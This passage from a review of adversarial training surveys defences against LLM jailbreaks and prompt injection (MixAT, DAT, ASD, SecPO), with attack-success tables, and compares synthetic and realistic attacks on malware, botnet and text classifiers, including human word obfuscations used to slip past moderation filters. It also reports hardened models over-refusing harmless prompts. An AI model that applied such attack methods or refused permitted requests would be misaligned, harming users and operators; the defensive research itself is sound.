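Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, tried to combine the speed of embedding perturbations with the variety of written attacks. Their method, MixAT, first takes a paraphrase $x'$ from a set $\mathcal{R}(x)$ of persuasive rewordings of the request, then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. This gives the perturbation set

$$\{E(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\}$$

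Some batches use the original request instead of a paraphrase. Generating the paraphrases takes little compute because it doesn't involve the model being trained. The table gives results for Zephyr. The fifth column is the share of requests for which at least one tested attack succeeded, and the last is the share of safe but alarming-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Hardened with | Paraphrases (%) | PAIR (%) | GCG (%) | At least one attack (%) | Safe prompts answered (%) |
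| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 40 | 42.5 | 5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15 | 55 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Paraphrases or embeddings, separately | 2.5 | 15 | 10 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15 | 74.0 |

Training on paraphrases protected Zephyr well against rewritten requests but poorly against GCG, while CAT protected it well against GCG but poorly against rewritten requests. With either method alone, at least one attack succeeded on 70% or more of the requests. Combining the methods reduced this to 22.5% when each batch used one or the other, and to 15% when MixAT applied CAT's perturbations to the paraphrases. The percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 test requests, so the two combinations differ by only about three requests.

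MixAT has an advantage against paraphrases because it was trained on them, but not on PAIR. Adding GCG examples to training lowered the combined success rate to 7.5% but took about eight times as much computation.

### Prompts missing from the training data

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors to explain the remaining weakness. Training may fail to find the worst perturbation of each prompt, and the training prompts may not represent the many ways to phrase a harmful request. In Mądry and colleagues' objective, the first error affects the worst-case loss $W$ for one example, and the second affects the average over the data. CAT addresses only the first error, so a model trained with it can withstand a heavily optimized attack but still answer the same request in another language.

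Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to write more prompts. Unlike an ordinary language model, which continues a text from left to right, a diffusion model can fill in any missing part, so it can start from a harmful reply and propose prompts that would lead to it. For each of 100 training requests, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were training against attacks, and then applied CAT to those. Like FreeLB++, their version of CAT limits the number of attack steps but sets no fixed distance limit.

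The results were tested on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. The "random variations" attack in the table makes many random changes to a prompt and succeeds if any version works.

| Model | Hardened with | GCG (%) | Random variations (%) | Diffusion-written prompts (%) | At least one attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 8B | nothing | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
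| | CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| | Diffusion-written prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| | DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | nothing | 92 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| | CAT | 9 | 11 | 92 | 93 |
| | DAT | 5 | 2 | 14 | 18 |

As with MixAT, training on written prompts and training on embedding perturbations protected against different attacks, and combining them worked best overall. DAT's large lead over CAT comes almost entirely from attacks that use diffusion-written prompts. DAT was also trained on such prompts, though the test used different requests.

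Increasing the number of training prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of diffusion-written prompts from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts also mattered, since the rate was 61% when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts.

They also prove that the average worst-case loss on diffusion-written prompts differs from the average on real ones by at most $2M\eta$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\eta$ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ in distribution from real ones. The bound is useful only if $\eta$ is small, which the theorem assumes without proof.

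### Why might embedding training help?

Fu and Wang (2026) give the first theoretical account of continuous adversarial training (CAT) in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a linear transformer, a heavily simplified language model, on in-context regression. The prompt contains $N$ worked examples of one linear rule, followed by a question, and the model has to infer the rule from the examples. A matrix $W^E$ converts each example into an embedding.

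During training, an attacker shifts the embeddings of all $N$ examples by up to $\epsilon$ each. During testing, an attacker shifts the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for appending text to a prompt. For a model that minimizes an upper bound on the training loss, the expected error under the test attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

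where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W^E$, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Increasing $\epsilon$ makes the first term smaller, so training against larger embedding changes gives a better guarantee against changes to the inputs. The second term does not shrink, and training can change the singular values as well, so the formula does not mean that a larger $\epsilon$ always helps.

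The intuition for this result is the containment argument. Shifting an input by $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, so if $\epsilon$ is at least that large, training covers every change available to the test attacker. Real language models do not meet this condition. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are about 1.4 lengths apart, far more than Xhonneux and colleagues' limit of 0.05 to 0.3. An appended string is also outside their perturbation set because it adds tokens. The theorem shows that training on embeddings can protect inputs in a simple model, but it does not explain why CAT helps so much against GCG.

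Fu and Wang's bound also suggests keeping the singular values close together, so they penalized the variance of these values. Results on six models were mixed. Vicuna gave much better answers than it did with CAT, but PAIR succeeded more often, and Llama 3.1 gave worse answers. The new method also gave the safety loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and this difference alone could explain better answers on harmless prompts.

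### Learning to turn back

CAT and DAT both train the model to give one fixed refusal. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) argue that because a language model writes its answer one token at a time, this training can teach it how to start refusing but not how to stop after it has started to comply. When they made a DAT-trained model continue from the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, it no longer refused directly, but mostly produced broken text and sometimes complied.

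Their method, ASD, trains on written attacks instead of embedding perturbations. In each round, it proceeds as follows:

1. Several automated attacks search for prompts that work against the current model.
2. The model answers these prompts, and a judge selects the harmful answers.
3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the original request, which it would normally refuse. It goes through the same harmful answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
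4. Training moves the attacked model's probabilities towards the teacher's. A similar term on harmless prompts keeps ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

At many points in a harmful answer, the teacher prefers words that lead back to a refusal, so the model learns to turn back from mistakes it actually makes. For any partial answer, let $r$ be the attacked model's probability of ending in a refusal and $r_T$ the teacher's. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that

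$$|r - r_T| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' possible continuations differ. The bound helps only if the teacher itself is likely to turn back.

On Qwen2.5, at least one attack succeeded for 14% of requests after ASD, compared with 44% after DAT. On Llama 3, the rates were 8% and 47%. Most of DAT's failures came from PAIR, which succeeded on 35% of requests on Qwen2.5 and 38% on Llama 3. Hu and colleagues had measured success rates of 0% and 8% for PAIR on their DAT models.

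ASD also uses a different loss and trains on the same types of attack that appear in the test, so this comparison does not show that written attacks are better training material than embeddings. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues applied two rounds of ASD to the Qwen model already trained with DAT, at least one attack succeeded on only 1% of requests. This is better than the result of five rounds of ASD alone, so the embedding training may have helped.

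### Refusing harmless requests

Attack success rates mean little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A common test is XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

All of these hardening methods made models refuse more of these prompts. Studies use different judges, so scores are comparable only within a study:

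- In Dékány and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 answered 98.0% of the safe prompts before hardening, 48.4% after CAT and 40.0% after MixAT. Training on paraphrases alone left it at 84.4%.
- Hu and colleagues found that Llama 3 fell from 66.0% to 46.4% after either CAT or DAT.
- Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 fell from 84.0% to 50.0% after DAT and 31.2% after ASD. When they removed the term for harmless prompts in a one-round test on Llama 3, the model refused all 250.

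Narrow training data is one reason robustness can fail to carry over. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that most harmful training requests are commands, such as "Give instructions". The model trained with R2D2 learned to refuse commands in general, including "Tell me a story", but answered some harmful requests phrased as polite questions. It refused more than half of 40 harmless commands. After CAT, Phi-3-Mini refused 35% of them, while the other models refused at most 5%.

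Standard knowledge tests can miss this problem because they often omit the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues included this formatting, Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions after hardening with CAT and none before.

CAT also lowers the quality of answers. Fu and Wang had a language model compare each chatbot's answers with those of an older reference model. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% before CAT to 16% afterwards, while Qwen2.5's fell from 91% to 77%. Mistral's attack success rates after CAT may therefore be low partly because the model has become worse at answering anything.

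### Counter-evidence from prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in untrusted material that a model processes, such as an email or web page. The model should ignore the instruction and carry on with the user's task. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding perturbations as a defence and found no benefit.

The researchers' baseline was Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model on fixed injected instructions made from templates. They compared it with versions of Llama 3.1 trained with ten adjustable embeddings added to each injection. Gradient steps changed these embeddings to make the model more likely to obey the injection. The researchers tried three positions for the embeddings, with five or ten steps for each. The table gives the success rate of simple template attacks and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

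| Training | Steps | Attack success (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | 98.1 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text attacks only | – | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Embeddings scattered through the injection | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

None of the six versions improved on fixed text, and the two that came closest lost much of their general ability. With 9,160 test examples, the difference between 2.2% and 1.8% could be due to chance, but the larger differences are not.

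Chen and colleagues therefore used text attacks for the rest of their work. For each of 19,157 training examples, another language model tried up to 240 times to write an injection that worked against the current model, and they trained on the best one. The run took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, so searching over text during training takes a lot of compute but is no longer impractical.

They also changed the loss. Let $x_{\text{inj}}$ be the input with the injection, $y_w$ the reply that does the user's task and $y_l$ the reply that obeys the attacker. Both the usual loss, DPO, and their own, SecPO, have the form

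$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the original model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The quantity $g(y)$ measures how much more likely the new model makes a reply than the original model did. DPO sets $x_{\text{ref}}$ to the injected input, so it holds the new model close to the original model's behaviour under attack, which is insecure. SecPO sets $x_{\text{ref}}$ to the same input without the injection, so it holds the new model close to behaviour worth keeping.

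The final test used a different search attack, with up to 800 attempts per example. The attack succeeded 89.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, 29.2% after training on searched text attacks with DPO, and 12.3% after the same training with SecPO. The models' general ability hardly changed.

### What could reconcile the results

The strength of the test is probably the most important difference. Chen and colleagues tested the embedding-trained versions only on template attacks, where the baseline failed just 1.8% of the time. Their own results show that this test can mislead. Training on searched text attacks with DPO also did slightly worse than the baseline on template attacks, at 2.3%, yet it cut the success rate of the strong attack by two thirds. If they had tested both methods only on template attacks, they might have rejected both.

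The loss may also matter. The embedding experiments used DPO, which compares the new model with the original model's behavior under attack. CAPO compares the new model with the original model's behavior on the unperturbed request, which is similar to SecPO's approach. Chen and colleagues did not try embeddings with the SecPO loss.

The tasks also differ in what the model has to learn. It can safely answer every harmful request with the same refusal, but to resist prompt injection it has to keep doing the user's task while ignoring part of its input, so the correct reply varies. Perturbed embeddings might disrupt the second task more easily. The perturbations differed too, since CAT changes the tokens already in a request, while Chen and colleagues inserted new ones.

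The choice of model is a less likely explanation. Chen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Fu and Wang found that CAT lowered PAIR's success rate on a model of the same family and size from 41.8% to 5.0%. The text attacks already included in Chen and colleagues' baseline are not a sufficient explanation, because adding embedding perturbations to paraphrases helped MixAT a great deal. Running the 800-attempt attack on the six embedding-trained versions would show whether they are no better than the baseline.

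## What distinguishes the synthetic examples that help

Synthetic examples fully protected the botnet detectors, partly protected the text classifiers and did almost nothing for the Windows malware detector. To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how synthetic and realistic attacks change an input. They concluded that synthetic examples help only if they change the same features as realistic ones and move inputs in the same direction and about as far.

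### The measurements

Let $x$ be an original input, and let $\delta_s$ and $\delta_r$ be the changes that a synthetic and a realistic attack make to it. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

$$\cos(\delta_s, \delta_r) = \frac{\delta_s \cdot \delta_r}{\|\delta_s\|\,\|\delta_r\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two attacks' perturbations is 1 if both attacks move the input in the same direction and 0 if they move it at right angles. Dyrmishi and colleagues averaged it over all the original inputs.

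They call their measure of distance aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered input, $D$ is straight-line distance, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered example of the attacker's target class that the model classifies correctly. Dividing by the distance to $x^{nn}$ makes results comparable across datasets with different scales.

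Suppose a malicious file has the feature vector (0, 0) and the nearest harmless file is at (6, 8), a distance of 10. A realistic attack moves the malicious file to (4, 3), a distance of 5, so its aggressiveness is 5/10 = 0.5. A synthetic attack that moves the file to (1, 0) has a similar direction to the realistic one, with a cosine of 0.8, but an aggressiveness of only 0.1. Another that moves it to (−3, 4) has the same aggressiveness as the realistic attack, but its direction is perpendicular, so the cosine is 0.

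To measure how spread out an attack's examples were, they summed the distances from each example to the average position $c$, $\sum_i \|\hat{x}_i - c\|$. They also counted how often each attack changed each feature. Text has no fixed list of features, so for text they measured spread using the vectors in the classifier's last hidden layer and skipped the feature comparison.

| Task | Attacks compared | Cosine | Aggressiveness, synthetic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection |
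| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug, TextFooler | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug, TextFooler | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Neris botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Rbot botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
| Virut botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Windows malware | PGD, AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | none |
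| Windows malware | U-MoEvA2, AIMED | 0.39 | 0.01 | 42.26 | none |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2, AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | none |

### Text and botnet traffic

Direction alone can't explain these results. The cosines for Rotten Tomatoes and Neris are almost equal, but robust accuracy against the realistic attack rose by only about four points on Rotten Tomatoes and from 0% to 100% on Neris.

The explanation fits the results less well when it also includes aggressiveness, or how far an attack moves an example. DeepWordBug's character edits moved reviews slightly farther than TextFooler did, while FENCE moved Neris and Virut traffic about four times as far as PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the botnet attacks similarly aggressive because their scores differ by at most 0.41, but the ratio is more informative than the difference when both scores are small. If direction and distance together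 explained which examples help, character edits would have protected the text classifiers at least as well as PGD protected the Neris detector.

The hardening method may account for part of this. Dyrmishi and colleagues modified PGD to stop as soon as an example fooled the detector. As adversarial training makes a detector harder to fool, PGD has to move inputs farther, up to its limit of 12. If the measured examples came from attacks on the original detector, the measured distance of 0.12 understates how far PGD moved the later training examples.

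The high text cosines may also be less meaningful than they look. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied the last-layer vectors of image classifiers. When an attack targeted a particular wrong class, the altered images' vectors ended up almost exactly at that class's average vector. If text classifiers behave similarly, any two attacks that turn a negative review into a "positive" one will move its vector in much the same direction, however they change the words.

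The effect is probably weaker in DistilBERT, since Su and colleagues trained their networks for 400 passes and TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips. A simple control would be to measure the cosine between TextFooler's change and the step from the original review to a random positive one. If that cosine were also near 0.9, we would learn little from the similarity between DeepWordBug and TextFooler.

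### The malware figures

For malware, PGD and both versions of MoEvA2 have the same mean cosine with AIMED, 0.39, and the same standard deviation, 0.17. This is suspicious because PGD changed almost all of the 24,222 features, while both versions of MoEvA2 changed only those that record byte frequencies.

This would make sense if the calculation compared the altered vectors themselves instead of the changes. The synthetic attacks hardly moved the files, so their three altered vectors would be close to the original and have nearly the same cosine with AIMED's. The 0.39 would then depend on how far AIMED moved the files and hardly at all on the direction of the synthetic changes. The paper's definition, "the vectors formed by the application" of the two attacks, allows either reading. Dyrmishi and colleagues released their code, so someone could check which one they used.

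AIMED's mean aggressiveness of 42.26 also needs caution, because the standard deviation is 629.34, about 15 times the mean, which suggests that a few very large values dominate. The standard deviation comes from *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that repeats the analysis. The original paper's table lists this number beside MoEvA2, apparently by mistake. Among 1,500 files, seven with an aggressiveness of about 9,000 would produce roughly this mean and standard deviation even if all the others scored zero. Such values could arise when a malicious file has an almost identical harmless neighbour, which makes the denominator tiny.

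AIMED probably did move files much farther than PGD, but the mean doesn't show by how much in a typical case. A median would.

### Spread and shared features

Spread fits the text results better. TextFooler's synonym swaps scored 39% higher on spread than DeepWordBug's character edits for negative reviews, 72% higher for positive reviews and 104% higher for offensive tweets, but only 6% higher for inoffensive tweets. This supports the idea that character edits reach only part of the region where synonym attacks succeed.

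However, the score is a sum, so an attack with more examples gets a higher score even if its examples are no more varied. If Dyrmishi and colleagues included only successful attacks, as they did in their plots, the two totals may cover different numbers of texts. An average avoids this problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), for example, measures the variety of attacks on a language model by the mean distance between pairs.

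Wide spread seems neither necessary nor sufficient for synthetic examples to help, as far as two-dimensional plots can show. Dyrmishi and colleagues report only such plots, not spread scores, for botnets and malware. In the botnet plot, PGD and FENCE examples formed separate islands, but PGD still gave full protection. The islands' relative positions changed with the plot's settings. MoEvA2's malware examples were more scattered than PGD's but didn't help.

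Other research does suggest that variety matters. McFadden and colleagues attribute the advantage of training Android detectors with REPLICANT to the diversity of the examples. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that training on several attacks improved resistance to unseen ones, but the benefit shrank when the test images came from a different dataset. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) describes jailbreaks of language models as combinations of simpler skills. The researchers could explain new attacks better as their collection of earlier skills grew, and they found that covering more skills, not just adding data, was important for defence.

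The features that both attacks changed best explain the botnet result. PGD changed every feature an attacker can alter, while FENCE changed only a few of them substantially. Both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 the most, so training against either attack would make the detector rely less on that number.

A dominant feature could produce the high cosine by itself. If FENCE changed only the port 443 feature, and PGD changed that feature 38 times as much as each of the other 431, the cosine between their changes would be 0.88, the value for Neris. The cosine would then add little evidence beyond the shared feature.

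For malware, counting the features that both synthetic and realistic attacks change would be misleading. AIMED changed 350 features in more than half of its examples, and 266 of those in every example. Many of these features record imported system functions. PGD changed nearly all features, so it must have changed most of these too, but probably by too little to affect the random forest. MoEvA2 didn't change the import features. It is therefore more useful to check whether a synthetic attack changes the features that determine the model's output by enough to alter it.

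Li and colleagues give a related explanation for why robustness to PGD did not carry over to MalGuise. PGD makes small changes to every pixel of the file's image, while MalGuise makes changes in a few places. A larger PGD budget still spreads the changes over the whole image, which may be why it did not reliably help.

### What three cases can show

With only three domains, several explanations will fit. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose their explanation after seeing which models became robust, and the domains also differed in model and hardening method. They say they also tried other methods, including detectors of distribution shift and plots of the loss, but left them out because the results weren't meaningful.

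A measure unrelated to transfer has a one in six chance of ranking three cases correctly. If researchers try six such measures independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about two in three. The analysis is useful for choosing what to test next, but in a proper test, researchers would keep the model and hardening method fixed, vary one property of the synthetic examples, and predict robust accuracy before measuring it.

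### Can more examples help if a few do not?

Dyrmishi and colleagues also propose that synthetic examples which don't help in small numbers won't help in any number. Only the malware experiment tests this, because character edits helped the text classifiers from the start and the botnet experiment didn't need more PGD examples. For malware, they increased the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 and saw no effect.

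That is a small increase, given that PGD could make about 34 million examples in the time AIMED needs for 1,500. Most of those would be near-copies unless the defender varied the starting points and budgets, since there were fewer than 9,000 malicious files to start from. A test on about 1,000 files could also miss an improvement of a point or two, so it is hard to establish at small scale that there was no improvement.

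The rule is reasonable if the attack's settings stay the same, because repeating a search confined to the wrong region only produces more examples from that region. But a fourfold test is far from enough to show that the examples will never help. Changing the settings can make a large difference. FreeLB, for example, protected much better against TextFooler once it could move word embeddings farther. After a failed trial, a defender should therefore change what the attack can reach before generating more examples.

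### Predicting transfer before training

The closest precedent for a prediction concerns ordinary image corruptions, such as blur and noise, rather than attacks. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built 512 training schemes from nine simple image changes. For each scheme, they sampled 100,000 transformations and measured how close the nearest one came to a given corruption:

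$$d = \min_{a \in A} \|f(a) - \bar{f}_c\|$$

Here $A$ is the set of sampled transformations, $f(a)$ is the average shift that transformation $a$ causes in a network's last hidden layer, and $\bar{f}_c$ is the average shift caused by the corruption. The network was not trained on any of the schemes. Error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The distance between the averages of the two sets predicted error poorly.

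Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained on a mixture of two corruptions, and error on one stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero, so a few similar examples were enough. If the same applies to attacks, averaging cosines over all examples, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, could hide the few synthetic examples that improve robustness.

For deliberate attacks, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, prove a bound on the gap between a model's losses $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ under two attacks:

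$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i) + r_2(x_i)\big) + D$$

Here $r_1(x_i)$ and $r_2(x_i)$ are the farthest each attack can move the model's scores for input $x_i$, $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with those scores, and $D$ allows for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model must be about equally robust to both, even if they move the scores in different directions. But the distances depend on the model being hardened, so they can't be known before training. A large bound also doesn't show that transfer will fail. Dai and colleagues use the result mainly to design a training penalty that keeps the scores from moving far.

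Geometric measurements can also conflict with direct tests. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that ranking training methods by these measurements gave the opposite order to ranking them by accuracy under standard attacks.

### A cheap pilot test

A defender could still use such measurements to choose which synthetic attacks to try. The proposed procedure below combines these ideas, and its thresholds would need checking in each domain.

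1. Make realistic examples from 300 original inputs. With AIMED this would take just under four hours. Then run each candidate synthetic attack on the same inputs with several budgets, which takes seconds with PGD.
2. Subtract the original vector from each altered one, so that later steps compare changes. For text, use an earlier layer as well as the last, since last-layer vectors may mostly reflect the flipped label.
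3. Set aside 100 of the realistic changes. Measure how far each is from the nearest of the other 200, and take the distance that covers 95 of them as the threshold. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) sets a similar threshold, from held-out real images, to judge whether an edited image is realistic.
4. Count how many of the 100 have a synthetic change within that threshold, starting with 200 synthetic changes. Repeat with 2,000 and 20,000. If the count doesn't rise, more examples from the same attack are unlikely to help.
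5. Undo parts of each realistic change to find out which features flipped the model's answer. Check whether the synthetic attack moves those features as far, using medians.
6. Harden a small copy of the model on the most promising synthetic examples, then run the realistic attack afresh on that copy and on an unhardened one.

The last step matters most because it measures transfer directly. With AIMED, attacking 200 files would take about two and a half hours per copy. The margin of error for each copy would be roughly six points, small enough to detect a gain like the 19 points from AIMED training but not a five-point gain. The defender should include at least one attack that scored badly in the earlier steps, because PGD's botnet examples looked quite separate from FENCE's and still gave full protection.

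## Attacks written by people and results from deployed systems

Nearly all the realistic attacks in the experiments so far were programs that edited an input until the model's answer changed. People who post abuse or send spam choose their own edits and can also write something new. Tests with human attackers and figures from deployed systems help show whether laboratory gains hold up against these attackers, but the cause of a gain is usually harder to identify in a deployed system.

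### How people alter words

Automated character edits only partly resemble the ones people make. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) listed every variant that three attacks could produce from a set of offensive words, then looked for those variants in real comments. TextBugger imitates typing errors and swaps letters for similar symbols, VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug, in the version they used, substitutes lookalike characters.

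| Attack | Variants found on Reddit (%) | Variants found in news comments (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextBugger | 51.6 | 7.1 |
| VIPER | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| DeepWordBug | 0 | 0.27 |

The two columns come from different tests. For Reddit, the researchers used only five words and counted a variant if at least 50 people had written it. For news sites, they used more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments. The zero for DeepWordBug is based on 31 variants and may not apply to the version in Dyrmishi and colleagues' text experiment, which also substituted ordinary letters ("pKorly").

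The table gives the share of machine-made edits that people also use. For a defender training a model, the share of human edits that would appear in the training data matters more. Le and colleagues give examples of human edits that the programs tend to miss. People capitalize part of a word to add an insult ("democRATs"), insert hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and repeat letters ("diiirty").

Le, Yiran and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, found that people alter words for emphasis as well as to get around a platform's moderation ("suic1de"). When they searched Twitter for "vaccine" in November 2021, 46% of the tweets were negative. Adding altered spellings to the search raised this to 61%. An altered spelling can therefore be useful evidence about a text, and a filter that silently corrects it discards that evidence.

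### Training on edits collected from real comments

To collect human-written variants of words, Le and colleagues started with 18 million texts from nine collections, chosen because they contained abuse or sensitive searches. They gave every word a code based on its sound. The code keeps the first letter or two, drops the later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar-sounding consonants sharing a digit. It also treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". For example, "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263. To find variants of a word, the program looks up words with the same code and keeps those that differ by only a few characters.

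An attack called ANTHRO uses a collection of more than 600,000 word variants. It finds the words a classifier relies on most and tries the collected variants of each. Crowdworkers and professional annotators judged that its edits preserved meaning better than TextBugger's and looked more like human writing.

ANTHRO's edits are also harder to undo. When a spelling corrector and two other steps cleaned the text before it reached the classifier, DeepWordBug succeeded about 2% of the time, TextBugger 66% and ANTHRO 74%, averaged over two models and three datasets.

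The defence was to fine-tune BERT on training texts altered with a separate set of variants collected from the 34 million news comments. ANTHRO's success rate fell from 72% to 41% on toxic comments, from 82% to 30% on hate speech and from 71% to 35% on cyberbullying. The improvement probably came from the altered texts, because the comparison was with ordinary BERT on the same tasks. Unlike in many tests of synonym defences, the defender did not have the attacker's list of substitutions.

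The protection was much weaker when the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, apparently because training on what people write did little against edits they seldom make. In that case, the training lowered the attack's success rate only from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying.

Le and colleagues also report that their retrained BERT beat the Perspective API, a toxicity detector that the New York Times and Reddit have used, by 3% to 14% on altered texts. This is weak evidence for the training method because Perspective is a separate product with its own training data, while BERT had been fine-tuned on the collection that supplied the test comments. They call the score precision, but all 200 test comments were toxic, so it seems to be the share of them that each detector caught, which doesn't account for false alarms.

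The Perspective results are more useful for measuring how much an attacker gains by searching for edits. Randomly replacing half the words with human-written variants lowered Perspective's score from 0.95 to 0.82. An attack that chose its edits from ANTHRO's and TextBugger's combined lists lowered the score to 0.12. Someone who types "democRATs" out of contempt is closer to the random replacement than to the attack.

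### Questions written to fool a model

A fixed set of human-written attacks has the same weakness as a machine-made one, because the writers can't adapt their attacks to the hardened model. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) let people attack the finished models directly. Each model answered questions by selecting text from a passage.

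The researchers trained the first model on SQuAD, a standard set of about 88,000 questions. They trained the second on SQuAD plus 30,000 questions that people had written to fool three earlier models. For the third, they trained a generator on those 30,000 questions and used it to produce about 315,000 more. They then checked the generated answers with six question-answering models. They kept a question if at least five models gave the intended answer, replaced the answer if at least two agreed on a different one, and discarded the remaining questions.

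The researchers assigned crowdworkers to the models at random, without saying which was which. Workers earned 20 cents per question, plus a 50-cent bonus for each valid question the model got wrong. The last column gives the models' scores on an existing set of questions written to fool RoBERTa, the type of model used here. Each score measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

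| Training questions | Live attackers succeed (%) | Score on existing attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 20.7 | 26.4 |
| Plus 30,000 written by people to fool models | 17.6 | 53.1 |
| Plus 315,000 written by a machine | 8.8 | 58.0 |
| Plus 1.5 million more, on other passages | 12.3 | 57.8 |

Adding the human-written questions doubled the score on existing attacks but barely slowed live attackers. Adding the machine-written ones slowed live attackers but barely changed the score on existing attacks. The existing attacks came from the same collection as the 30,000 training questions, so familiarity with the collection's style probably raised the score on that test.

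Most of these machine-written questions are sensible ones that anyone could ask, so they are not synthetic perturbations in the sense used for PGD. The result supports training on examples that are both easy to produce and valid. It is less clear that the examples had to be adversarial, because the third model was also trained on several times as much data as the second, and in a different order.

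In a smaller comparison, Bartolo and colleagues trained models only on generated questions, using the same number for each. A model scored 28.8 on the existing attacks when the generator had learned from both ordinary and adversarial questions, and 22.3 when it had learned only from ordinary ones. The adversarial style seems to matter, but they did not repeat this comparison with live attackers.

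### How long it takes to find a failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) controlled the amount of training data in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They built a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then looked for injuries that it missed.

The researchers hardened the classifier in three rounds. They added 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases of such examples by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 examples that contractors wrote using a tool that highlighted the words most affecting the classifier's score and suggested replacements. For every example added, they removed an ordinary one, so they trained each version on 166,210 examples.

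Hardening roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 to 26 with it. The contractors saw the classifier's score as they wrote, so they could adapt to each version. Hardening had no visible effect on ordinary text, where every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. All versions also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, because the researchers had set a very cautious threshold.

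The gain can mostly be credited to the adversarial examples, although one other small difference remains between the training sets. More of the added examples than of the removed ones described injuries, so by the paper's percentages, the final classifier trained on about 27% more injurious examples than the first. Their exact number mattered less because the training procedure repeated injurious examples.

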